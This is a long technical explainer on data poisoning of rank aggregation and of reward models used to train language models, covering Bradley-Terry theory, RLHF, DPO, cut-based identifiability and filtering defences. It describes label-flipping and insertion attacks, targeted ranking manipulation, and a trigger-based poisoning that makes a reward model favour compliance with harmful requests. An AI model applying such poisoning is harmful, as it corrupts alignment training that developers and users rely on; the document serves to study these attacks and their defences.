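# Poisoned rankings and neural reward models: which results from rank aggregation carry over

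## What is learned from comparisons, and what can an attacker change?

Rank aggregation combines many comparisons of a fixed set of items into a single ranking, or into one score per item. It is used in sports leagues, elections and recommendation systems, and has a large statistical theory. A reward model is a more recent use of the same kind of data. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the quality of the response. It learns from people's judgements about which of several responses they prefer, and developers use its scores to guide the training of language models. Anyone who can falsify some of the comparisons can spoil the ranking or the reward model, an attack called data poisoning. Theorists have worked out how much falsified data rank aggregation can tolerate. The theory for reward models is newer and less developed, which makes the older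 results attractive to borrow.

A public chatbot leaderboard is a plain case of rank aggregation, in which people vote between two models' answers and the votes determine the ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 matches per model. The leaderboard only has to score models that have been compared. In reward modelling, the items are responses, and each typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. The trained model must also score responses no annotator has read, to prompts no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues put the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate scores from random pairs at the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models have far fewer, but they still work because training doesn't estimate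 a separate score for each response.

### Two models of choice

Both problems usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each item i has a score $u_i$, and the probability that it beats item j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i-u_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of log 3, about 1.10, gives odds of three to one. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the odds. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, making the scores sum to zero. This determines the scores only if the comparison graph, in which an edge joins two items that somebody has compared, is connected. If the graph is in two pieces, raising every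 score in one piece by the same amount relative to the other does not change the odds for any pair that has been compared.

Annotators often rank a whole list instead of picking from a pair. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to that case. The probability of the ranking $i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_k$ is

$$P(i_1 \succ \dots \succ i_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{u_{i_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{u_{i_l}}}.$$

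Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, interpret a ranking of k items as k−1 successive choices, in which the annotator picks the best of the k items, then the best of the remaining k−1, and so on. If items A, B and C have scores of log 3, 0 and −log 3, the annotator picks A first with probability 9/13 and then B with probability 3/4, so the ranking A, B, C has probability of about 0.52. For k = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

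These are strong assumptions. Plackett–Luce rests on Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on the list. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Fang and colleagues note that this limit applies to reward models as well as to score-based rankings.

### From a table of scores to a function

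A reward model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces the free score $u_i$ by a function $r_\theta(x,y)$ of the prompt x and the response y, with parameters θ that all prompts and responses share. If $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one, maximum-likelihood training minimises the average over all comparisons of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

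The best-documented example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and had the model output a single number instead. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into all the pairs it implied, a step called full breaking, and computed the loss over those pairs. Since the loss does not change when all rewards shift by the same amount, they fixed the zero point by giving the annotators' own demonstrations a mean reward of 0. But each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well.

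Theorists mostly study a simpler version. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Here φ(x, y) is an embedding, a list of d numbers that the pretrained network computes just before its last layer. The embedding stays fixed and training adjusts only the last layer, θ. The probability that one response beats another becomes

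$$\sigma(\theta^\top v), \qquad v=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l),$$

where v is the feature difference. This is ordinary logistic regression with v as the input. Zhu and colleagues say openly that InstructGPT's training could change φ as well, and that they hold it fixed to make the analysis tractable. Theorems of this kind therefore describe a real reward model only as far as its embedding stays put during training.

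### Rank aggregation as a special case

Suppose item i has the feature vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Then $\theta^\top e_i$ is $\theta_i$, a free score, and the feature difference for a comparison of i with j is $e_i-e_j$. Estimating a separate score for each item therefore means fitting the linear reward model with indicator features, as both Zhu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues observe. Sun and colleagues credit Springall, in 1973, with the opposite step of replacing free scores with a linear combination of descriptive variables, which let analysts predict a team's score before its first match.

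An example with three items shows what the change of features does. Suppose annotators compare A with B four times and A wins three, they compare B with C four times and B wins three, and nobody compares A with C. A win of A over B enters the regression as (1, −1, 0), and a win of B over C as (0, 1, −1). The score gaps between A and B and between B and C can vary independently, so the likelihood peaks where each predicted win rate equals the observed 3/4. Both gaps are then log 3, and the scores of A, B and C are 1.10, 0 and −1.10. The fit also predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten.

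Summing $vv^\top$ over the eight comparisons gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 & 0\\ -4 & 8 & -4\\ 0 & -4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Laplacian of the comparison graph is a matrix whose diagonal counts how often each item appeared and whose other entries count, with a minus sign, how often each pair was compared. Much of the theory of rank aggregation is based on this matrix. Its rows sum to zero, which reflects the fact that the scores are determined only up to an added constant. In Zhu and colleagues' error bound for linear reward models, the covariance matrix of the feature differences plays the same role. With indicator features, it equals the Laplacian divided by n, the number of comparisons.

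A model can instead describe the same three items by one shared feature, such as how detailed a response is, with values 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The model then has a single parameter, θ. Every comparison is between responses one step apart in detail, and the more detailed one wins six times out of eight, so θ is log 3 and the gaps are the same as before. An attacker then reverses one label, a win of A over B. The model also scores a fourth response, D, which has a feature value of 3 and which no annotator has seen.

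| Fit | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap D–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scores, honest labels | 1.10 | 1.10 | none |
| Free scores, one label reversed | 0 | 1.10 | none |
| Shared feature, honest labels | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| Shared feature, one label reversed | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.53 |

Sharing parameters reduces a false label's effect on the pair it compares but spreads the effect to other items. With free scores, the false label eliminates the A–B gap and leaves the B–C gap unchanged. With the shared feature, it does less damage to the A–B gap because the honest B–C comparisons help determine the same parameter. However, it also damages the B–C gap, even though all the B–C labels are honest, and it affects D as well.

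Free scores cannot be fitted to real preference data. If every response appears in only one comparison, the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs, and the likelihood keeps rising as the winner's score goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's classical result that finite maximum-likelihood scores exist only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. Ranking several responses to the same prompt makes the connected pieces of the graph larger, but responses to different prompts are never compared, so only the shared function connects the pieces.

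### How the scores train a language model

Ouyang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Annotators first write model answers, and developers fine-tune a language model on them. Annotators then rank responses, and developers train the reward model on the rankings. In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

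$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model answers x with y, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, and β sets the penalty for departing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so almost all the harm from a corrupted reward model comes from how it scores responses that annotators never judged.

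Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, gets by without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward r, the language model that maximises the penalised objective has the closed form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise over the language model itself:

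$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

DPO's reward is implicit in the ratio of the two models' probabilities. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that if the log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation, the expression inside σ becomes β(θᵀv − b), where b is a known offset that depends only on the reference model. Linear DPO is therefore also logistic regression on feature differences, so results about poisoning can often be transferred between it and linear reward models.

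Some current training uses no preference labels. For instance, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can score a model's answers with a fixed rule that checks them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves an attacker who corrupts preference labels with nothing to corrupt, at least where one trusted party runs the whole training.

### What the attacker may change

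The most limited attacker can only flip labels, reversing which of two responses is recorded as preferred. In the regression, a flip turns v into −v. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker on DPO who keeps the dataset the same size and looks for the smallest set of flips that makes training produce a policy within a set distance of the attacker's target policy. A variant caps the number of flips at K. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) also restricts the attacker to flips, and contrasts this with the usual poisoning setting, in which attackers add malicious examples.

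Research on rank aggregation has often assumed a more powerful attacker. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) assumes an adversary who sees all the honest data and the true scores, then inserts, deletes or changes a fraction of the comparisons. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also allows insertions, deletions and flips, but its attacker aims only to put a chosen item at the top of the list, whereas an attacker of a reward model has a wider choice of aims.

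An attacker who inserts a comparison also has more choices with a reward model than in rank aggregation. Ma and colleagues stress that in rank aggregation a comparison consists of two candidates and an order between them, with no features and no later test phase, so an attacker who adds one can only name items that are already being ranked. A comparison for a reward model contains text, and whoever writes the text chooses the features. In the one-feature example above, at the honest estimate, a false comparison between a response with the value 20 and one with the value 0 pulls on θ more than twenty times as hard as a false comparison of A with B. Unlike a comparison in rank aggregation, text can also carry a trigger, a string or property of the prompt that switches on planted behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* gives an example in which the altered data teach the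 reward model to favour compliance with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

Finally, the attacker may control some of the annotators. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) divides annotators into a faithful and an adversarial population. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) lets malicious voters collude with full knowledge of the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, so one dishonest contractor with an average workload would account for about 2.5% of the annotators and of the rankings. A poison rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts pairs, rankings or annotators.

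### Corruption and honest disagreement

Annotators disagree even without an attacker. Those who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this disagreement. Sun and colleagues derive the model by assuming that each annotator perceives the true quality of a response with a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. Under the model, when the quality gap between two responses is 1.10, one honest annotator in four prefers the weaker response.

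Carelessness adds random flips, which are fairly harmless to the order of the items. If every label flips with probability ε, a true win probability p becomes ε + (1−2ε)p. For any ε below one half, this stays on the same side of one half as p, so the gaps shrink but the better item remains ahead, given enough data. An attacker chooses which labels to flip. In the three-item example, random flips at a rate of 25% would hit two of the eight labels on average and lower A's expected win rate against B from 75% to 62.5%. An attacker with the same two flips uses both on A's wins over B, which leaves A with one win in four and reverses the order. Yang and colleagues distinguish random noise from strategic flips in this way, and they observe that most existing robust versions of RLHF and DPO address random noise or shifts in the distribution of preferences.

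A single false label is also hard to distinguish from honest disagreement where annotators disagree more than a quarter of the time. On a leaderboard, thousands of other votes on the same model can expose a false vote, but when one person has judged a pair of responses once, there are no other votes on that pair to compare with. The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the Bradley–Terry objective for modelling only which response won and leaving out the qualities that decided it.

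The proven guarantees against poisoning in rank aggregation apply to free scores on a comparison graph. A reward model instead shares its parameters across all responses, often learns from k-way labels (one annotator's ranking of k responses to the same prompt), and is used on prompts that nobody labelled. The case of indicator features shows that the two problems have a common core, so the older guarantees have some relevance to reward models. The question is which of them still hold with shared parameters, k-way labels and new prompts.

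## What has been proved about poisoned rank aggregation?

For pairwise comparisons, theorists know exactly how much corruption makes the true scores unrecoverable, at least under idealised conditions. Agarwal and colleagues measure corruption by the number of compared pairs an attacker has rewritten, and Datar and colleagues measure it by the number of hostile voters. Both groups give algorithms that recover the scores from corrupted data, but the algorithm for corrupted pairs has been proved to work only when corruption is far below the level that makes recovery impossible.

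### A majority across every cut

Agarwal and colleagues give each edge of the comparison graph one label, the share of L comparisons that item i won against item j. An attacker who corrupts an edge can replace its label with any value, so the poison rate counts compared pairs rather than single comparisons. If we replace each score $u_i$ with a positive weight $w_i=e^{u_i}$, i beats j with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. Agarwal and colleagues remove sampling noise by letting L go to infinity, so every uncorrupted label equals the true win probability. The remaining problem is identifiability, whether the true weights are the only ones that the corrupted data allow.

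The example has five items with weights 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21 (each divided by 70) and seven compared pairs. The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2, one of which is the weakest item. Only three pairs compare one of these two items with one of the other three, and the attacker rewrites the labels of those pairs.

| Pair | True win rate of the first item | Rewritten win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
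| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |

The weights 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 now fit all seven labels perfectly, so nothing in the data looks wrong. Item 2 comes first, item 1 rises from last place to second, and item 5 drops from first to third. The attack multiplies the odds of items 1 and 2 against the others by 3.5, which adds log 3.5, about 1.25, to both their scores. Because the two scores rise together, the label between items 1 and 2 still fits, and so do the three labels among items 3, 4 and 5. In a connected graph, only the pairs that cross a cut fix the scores on one side relative to those on the other, so an attacker who controls those pairs can shift one side's scores by any amount.

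Agarwal and colleagues prove that this kind of attack is the only one that identifiability has to withstand. With unlimited repeats per pair, the true weights are identifiable if and only if

$$|E_u(S, V\setminus S)| > |E_a(S, V\setminus S)| \quad\text{for every cut } (S, V\setminus S),$$

where V is the set of items, $E_u$ is the set of uncorrupted edges and $E_a$ the set of corrupted ones. Honest pairs must outnumber corrupted pairs across every division of the items into two groups.

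An attacker who controls exactly half of the pairs that cross a cut can already make the true weights impossible to identify. Take two sets of weights, w and w′, that differ only by a shift across the cut, and divide the crossing pairs into halves. Suppose w is true and the attacker rewrites one half to fit w′. Now suppose w′ is true and the attacker rewrites the other half to fit w. The two datasets are identical, so no algorithm can tell which weights are true. If the attacker controls more than half of the crossing pairs, the false weights fit better than the true ones. In the five-item example, if the attacker rewrites only the two pairs of item 1 that cross the cut, six of the seven labels agree with the false weights and five agree with the true ones.

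To prove the other direction, suppose two different sets of weights both agree with a majority of the labels across every cut. Put two items in the same group if both sets give the same odds between them. The two sets differ, so there are at least two groups. Take the cut between one group and everything else. The two sets give different odds for every pair that crosses it, so each label can agree with only one of them, and they cannot both agree with a majority.

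Limiting the corruption at each item is not enough to satisfy this condition. For example, suppose there are two groups of 50 items, with every pair compared within each group and each item also compared with one partner in the other group. That makes 2,500 pairs, of which only 50 cross between the groups. An attacker who rewrites 25 of those 50 has corrupted 1% of all pairs and at most one of the 50 pairs at any item, yet the offset between the two groups can no longer be recovered. The three-item chain discussed earlier, with A compared with B and B with C, is even more fragile, because each pair is a cut by itself and any labels fit some set of scores. Cuts this weak also occur in practice. Agarwal and colleagues examined two datasets from earlier ranking research, GIF and YouTube, and found cuts where corrupting a single pair was enough.

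### One quarter of the pairs on a random graph

Checking the condition directly is impractical for a large collection, because n items have $2^{n-1}-1$ cuts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore study Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each possible pair becomes an edge independently with probability p. If p is at least a large enough constant times log n / n, such a graph has no sparse cuts. A cut with s items on one side has close to s(n−s)p crossing pairs. The attacker may add, delete or rewrite pairs, up to a fraction γ of the original pairs at each item.

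The threshold is γ = 1/4. At any lower rate, the true weights are identifiable with high probability whatever the attacker does, and at any higher rate some attack makes them unidentifiable. A rough count shows why. Each item belongs to about np compared pairs, so an attacker can corrupt at most about γsnp of the pairs that link a group of s items to the rest. If the group contains no more than half of all items, at least about snp/2 pairs link it to the rest. The attacker needs to corrupt half of those, or at least about snp/4, which exceeds the limit when γ is below 1/4. When γ is above 1/4, the attacker can divide the items into two equal halves. About half of each item's pairs link it to the other half, so rewriting a little more than half of those means changing a little more than a quarter of the item's pairs.

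Below the threshold, a proposed answer is easy to check, because only the true weights agree with more than three quarters of the labels at every item. Finding the true weights is harder. Agarwal and colleagues' method looks for contradictions around cycles in the comparison graph. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds of i over j are $w_i/w_j$, so multiplying the true odds around a cycle cancels the weights and gives 1. If the product is anything else, at least one label on the cycle is corrupt. In the five-item example, suppose the attacker rewrites only the label for items 1 and 3. Around the triangle of items 1, 3 and 4, the odds are then 7/4 for 1 over 3, 1 for 3 over 4, and 2 for 4 over 1, and their product is 3.5. If the attacker also rewrites the label for items 1 and 4, the product around this triangle returns to 1. Rewriting the label for items 2 and 4 as well removes the last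 contradiction.

The algorithm assigns each pair a level of suspicion between 0 and 1. The levels around every short inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, the total at any one item must stay small, and a linear program finds the smallest overall total that meets both requirements. The algorithm then discards the most suspicious pairs and fits the rest with an ordinary ranking method. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this recovers the weights if

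$$\gamma \le \frac{\log(np)}{125\,\log n},$$

a rate of order log d / log n, where d is the average number of pairs per item. Since d cannot exceed n, the proven rate is never above 1/125, or 0.8%. With 10,000 items and about 1,000 pairs at each, it allows six corrupted pairs per item, whereas identifiability allows almost 250. In sparse graphs, where d is of order log n, the proven rate falls towards zero as n grows. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do better on sparse graphs.

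Within that range, corruption has little effect on accuracy. The error with finite L is of order $\sqrt{\log n/L}$, the same rate as for honest data. In experiments, the filter also worked at corruption rates well above the proven one. On simulated data with 50 items, the researchers corrupted pairs across an equal split at rates from 5% to 25% per item. The error of two standard estimators rose steadily with the rate, while the filter's error stayed flat until the rate became too large. The filter also gave accurate estimates on comparisons derived from sushi rankings and an Irish election. However, the researchers chose those two datasets because they contained full rankings, from which they could build a well-connected graph, and in the simulation with sampled votes they drew nearly 1,600 comparisons for each pair.

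### When voters are hostile

Hostile voters usually corrupt a few of the votes on many pairs. If one voter in ten is hostile and each pair receives 100 votes from voters chosen at random, only about one pair in 38,000 has no hostile vote. Almost every edge is then corrupted by Agarwal and colleagues' definition, and the theorem about cuts gives no guarantee. Datar and colleagues instead assume that F of the K voters are hostile and may vote as they like, while the other K−F are honest and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Earlier research such as *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* assumed that hostile voters only reverse the honest probabilities.

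Datar and colleagues first examine Rank Centrality, a popular method by Negahban, Oh and Shah. It turns the comparisons into a random walk over the items. The walk moves from item i to a compared item j with probability proportional to how often j beat i, and otherwise stays at i. An item's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends on it. If the win rates exactly match the Bradley–Terry model, these shares are the true weights. If A beats B three times in four, the walk spends three quarters of its time on A.

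Now let one voter in five be hostile and always vote for B. A's overall win rate drops to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the walk spends 60% of its time on A. The odds of A over B have fallen from 3 to 1.5, and collecting more votes brings the estimate closer to this wrong value. More generally, Datar and colleagues prove that the relative error of Rank Centrality goes to zero as the data grow if all votes are honest, but if a constant fraction of voters are hostile and always choose the weaker item, there are true weights for which the error stays above a constant. Giving every item the same score without looking at the votes would also have constant error. The attackers need to know which item is weaker, but they don't need to see the honest votes or the comparison graph.

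Their remedy removes suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality, and it depends on controlling which voters compare which items. For each item, whoever runs the ranking draws a random panel of L voters and asks every member to compare that item with all of its neighbours in the graph. For every way of dividing the neighbours into two groups, the algorithm computes a total for each voter by adding the votes about one group and subtracting the votes about the other. As long as most voters are honest, the median total is close to the honest value. If too many voters are far from the median on the same division, the algorithm removes them. Hostile voters can escape removal by staying close to the median on every division, but then they can't move the scores much.

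The number of divisions doubles with each neighbour, so Datar and colleagues also give a faster version that handles the neighbours in small batches and runs in time of order n². On Erdős–Rényi graphs, its error goes to zero as n grows if the hostile share is below one half by a fixed margin. This guarantee requires on the order of log n neighbours per item and at least on the order of log n votes per compared pair. Without attackers, Rank Centrality needs only a constant number of votes per pair. The constants are also large, and for 1,000 items the theorem requires more than 240 votes on each compared pair, even if hostile voters are rare.

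Datar and colleagues show that once hostile voters make up half of the total, no algorithm can bring the error towards zero for all weights with a probability above 1/2. Suppose the honest half votes according to w, and the hostile half votes as honest voters would if the weights were w′. Exchanging the roles produces votes that look exactly the same, so an algorithm that comes close to w in the first case is wrong in the second if w and w′ are far apart. The argument is the same as for a tie across a cut, with voters in place of pairs. The limit of one quarter applies to the pairs at each item and the limit of one half applies to the voters, so the two are not directly comparable.

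The practical evidence for the filter is weaker than the theorem suggests. Datar and colleagues calculate that the cut-offs used in the proof are so cautious that the fast version removes no voters, and so behaves exactly like Rank Centrality, until there are about 10²¹ items. They loosened the cut-offs for their experiments. In simulations with 200 items and 100 votes per pair, Rank Centrality's order became essentially random once about 30% of voters were hostile and always chose the weaker item. When hostile voters all followed one fixed order, the attack that worked best against the filter, the filter roughly halved the error in the scores. On data from 5,000 people who each ranked ten kinds of sushi, it did better than Rank Centrality for most attacks and shares of hostile voters, but it improved the order only slightly.

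### Targeted attacks on two standard methods

Ma and colleagues show what an attacker can do when nothing filters the data. They attack Rank Centrality and HodgeRank. HodgeRank fits scores by least squares, treating each win of i over j as a measurement of $u_i-u_j$ with the value 1. If A beats B three times in four and there are no other items, the fitted gap is 0.5, A's winning margin as a share of the votes. The attacker wants a chosen item to come first and may alter any number of comparisons. An attacker with full access to the data can pick the scores that HodgeRank should return and find counts that produce them, while changing the original counts as little as possible. Ma and colleagues prove that this succeeds whenever such counts exist. For Rank Centrality, they construct a random walk that spends the attacker's chosen share of time at each item, and derive false comparisons from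 it. The attack has a reversible version, in which the walk moves between any two items equally often in each direction, and an irreversible version, in which it need not.

They tested the attacks on two real datasets. One has 8,017 judgements by 94 people, who compared pairs of faces from 30 photographs and said which was older. The other, which they call the Dublin data, has 64,081 ballots on 14 candidates from a 2002 Irish election, which they converted into 652,817 comparisons. They varied the item that the attacker wanted to promote and how much the attacker knew about the data and the scores. The results below are based on how often the chosen item came first.

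| Attack | Face ages | Dublin election |
|---|---|---|
| HodgeRank | 14 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| Rank Centrality, reversible version | 13 of 15 | 12 of 12 |
| Rank Centrality, irreversible version | 5 of 15 | 0 of 12 |

Ma and colleagues write that the attacks totally manipulated the election results, but this is true only of the first two rows. On the face data, even successful attacks often left the remaining items in an order far from the one the attacker wanted. The alterations can be hard to see. In one simulated case, the altered counts had a correlation of 0.999 with the originals. But the experiments don't limit how much the attacker can change, so they don't establish a minimum poison rate, and they cover two methods that have no defence. The theorem about cuts better shows how little poisoning is needed in principle. In an election where voters have compared all 14 candidates with each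 other, each candidate appears in 13 of the 91 pairs, and rewriting seven of those 13 makes that candidate's score unidentifiable for every method.

Ma, Xu and colleagues had earlier described an untargeted attack in *Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021). They tried only to make the ranking worse, and sharply reduced its correlation with the true order. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (2024), Ma, Xu and colleagues pointed out that both attacks assume access that real attackers often lack. For example, nobody can change the result of a match after it has ended. They therefore consider an attacker who can only insert false comparisons while the data are still coming in and doesn't know which honest comparisons will follow. They report that this attacker can also decide which item comes first under HodgeRank and Rank Centrality. They correctly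 object that recovery guarantees like those of Agarwal and colleagues offer no defence against an attacker without limits, but no defence could exist, because such an attacker can replace the whole dataset with one that fits any ranking.

### What the proofs assume

The guarantees concern the accuracy of scores for a fixed set of items. They do not cover an item that appears after the data are complete, such as a new response that a reward model has to score.

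They also need the comparison graph to be connected, and most need much more than that. The theorem about cuts applies to any connected graph but gives little protection if some cut is sparse. The one-quarter threshold and both filters rely on random graphs in which every item has at least on the order of log n neighbours. Preference data for reward models form many disconnected pieces, so they meet none of these conditions.

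These results depend on having many votes per pair. Agarwal and colleagues prove their identifiability results for unlimited repeats, when any deviation from the true win rate is a sign of tampering. With only one vote per pair, honest votes often contradict each other. If three items are equally good and each pair gets one honest vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. Datar and colleagues also need the same voter to judge one item against many others, so that the voter's pattern can be compared with those of other voters. Both groups assume that all honest votes follow a single Bradley–Terry model. Where honest people have different tastes, a filter may mistake a minority opinion for an attack.

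Finally, the theorem about cuts concerns recovering every score, which is more than many users need. If an attacker corrupts enough pairs to hide which of the two worst items in a thousand is better, identifiability has failed, although someone who only wants to know the best item loses nothing. Datar and colleagues instead measure the overall error in the weights, which depends mostly on the items with large weights, so it can be small even when the order of the weak items is seriously wrong.

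## How many false pairs does one false ranking produce?

A false ranking of k responses produces between one and k(k−1)/2 false pairs, depending on how far it departs from the honest order. The longest lists in InstructGPT's training data have nine responses, so the maximum is 36. An attacker gets all of these pairs by falsifying a single ranking. The damage also depends on the list's weight in training and on the loss function.

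### How InstructGPT used rankings

Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings to collect comparisons faster. An annotator first rated each response to a prompt from 1 to 7, then ranked all the responses. Full breaking turns a ranking of k responses into k(k−1)/2 pairs, one for every two responses, with the higher-ranked response as the winner. If an annotator only names a favourite, breaking gives just the k−1 pairs in which the favourite beats another response. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves*, a 2024 paper on which products a seller should offer, uses this shorter version and treats each pair as an independent comparison.

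Each prompt had four to nine responses, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs, and the 33,207 training prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. The researchers encouraged annotators to tie responses of similar quality and then dropped the tied pairs, so the true number was lower than the list lengths imply.

Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response belongs to k−1 pairs, so the model could meet the same text in up to eight separate updates. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and divided their loss by the number of pairs:

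$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. It also saved computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

Grouping also limits a false ranking's direct effect to one update. Training made one pass over the data in batches of 64 prompts, or about 519 updates, and a false ranking is one of the 64 lists in a single batch. With shuffled pairs, its 36 false labels would have been scattered over many updates. Grouping probably makes the model less likely to memorise a false ranking, but the researchers tested grouping only on ordinary data.

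Researchers still train on k-way labels. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking and breaking the ranking into pairs. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models pervasive in the later training of language models. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used a vision-language model instead of a person to rank three to five images of a simulated robot arm by task progress. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the Plackett–Luce formula to rankings of whole comparisons, ordered by how strong the preference was. These papers don't establish which format the largest developers use today.

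### Counting the flips

A false ranking flips each pair of responses that it puts in the opposite order from the honest ranking. Moving one response by m places flips m pairs.

| Change to the honest ranking | Pairs flipped | k = 4 (6 pairs) | k = 9 (36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | 1 | 1 (17%) | 1 (3%) |
| Move the last response to first | k−1 | 3 (50%) | 8 (22%) |
| Swap the first and the last | 2k−3 | 5 (83%) | 15 (42%) |
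| Put all in random order (average) | k(k−1)/4 | 3 (50%) | 18 (50%) |
| Reverse the whole ranking | k(k−1)/2 | 6 (100%) | 36 (100%) |

An attacker who submits a ranking can flip only combinations of pairs that leave a consistent order. Four responses form six pairs, which can be labeled in 64 ways, but the responses have only 24 possible orders. With nine responses, there are about 69 billion ways to label the pairs and 362,880 orders. An attacker who wants just one false label, with the worst of k responses beating the best, must also rank every response in between below the worst or above the best, so the ranking contains at least k−1 false pairs. These false pairs are consistent with each other, so a single ranking contains no cycle that would reveal the attack.

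Some false rankings flip no more pairs than ordinary disagreement does. If the 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators applies evenly to all pairs, two honest annotators who rank the same nine responses differ on about ten of the 36 pairs on average. An attacker who moves the last response to first place flips only eight. With four responses, honest annotators differ on an average of 1.6 of the six pairs, and the same move flips three, so it stands out more. But honest annotators presumably disagree mostly about responses of similar quality, while this attacker also ranks the worst response above the best. A check that accounts for the size of the quality gaps would therefore be more likely to detect the attack than one that only counts disagreements.

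A false ranking is much worse when judged by the theorem about cuts, which requires an honest majority across each cut. If only one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, that annotator supplies every edge between them in the comparison graph and so controls every cut that separates them. Moving the last of nine responses to first place flips only 22% of the pairs, but it flips all eight that include the moved response. Nothing in that prompt's data can then correct the response's position, so the correction has to come from other annotators who rank the same responses, or from parameters that the reward model shares with other prompts.

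### Counts and rates

If all rankings have the same length, the share of pairs that are poisoned cannot exceed the share of rankings that are poisoned, because full breaking multiplies honest labels as well as false ones. Reversing 1% of the rankings flips exactly 1% of the pairs, whether each ranking gives 6 pairs or 36. Smaller changes flip fewer pairs. For example, moving the last response to first place in 1% of nine-way rankings flips 0.22% of all pairs.

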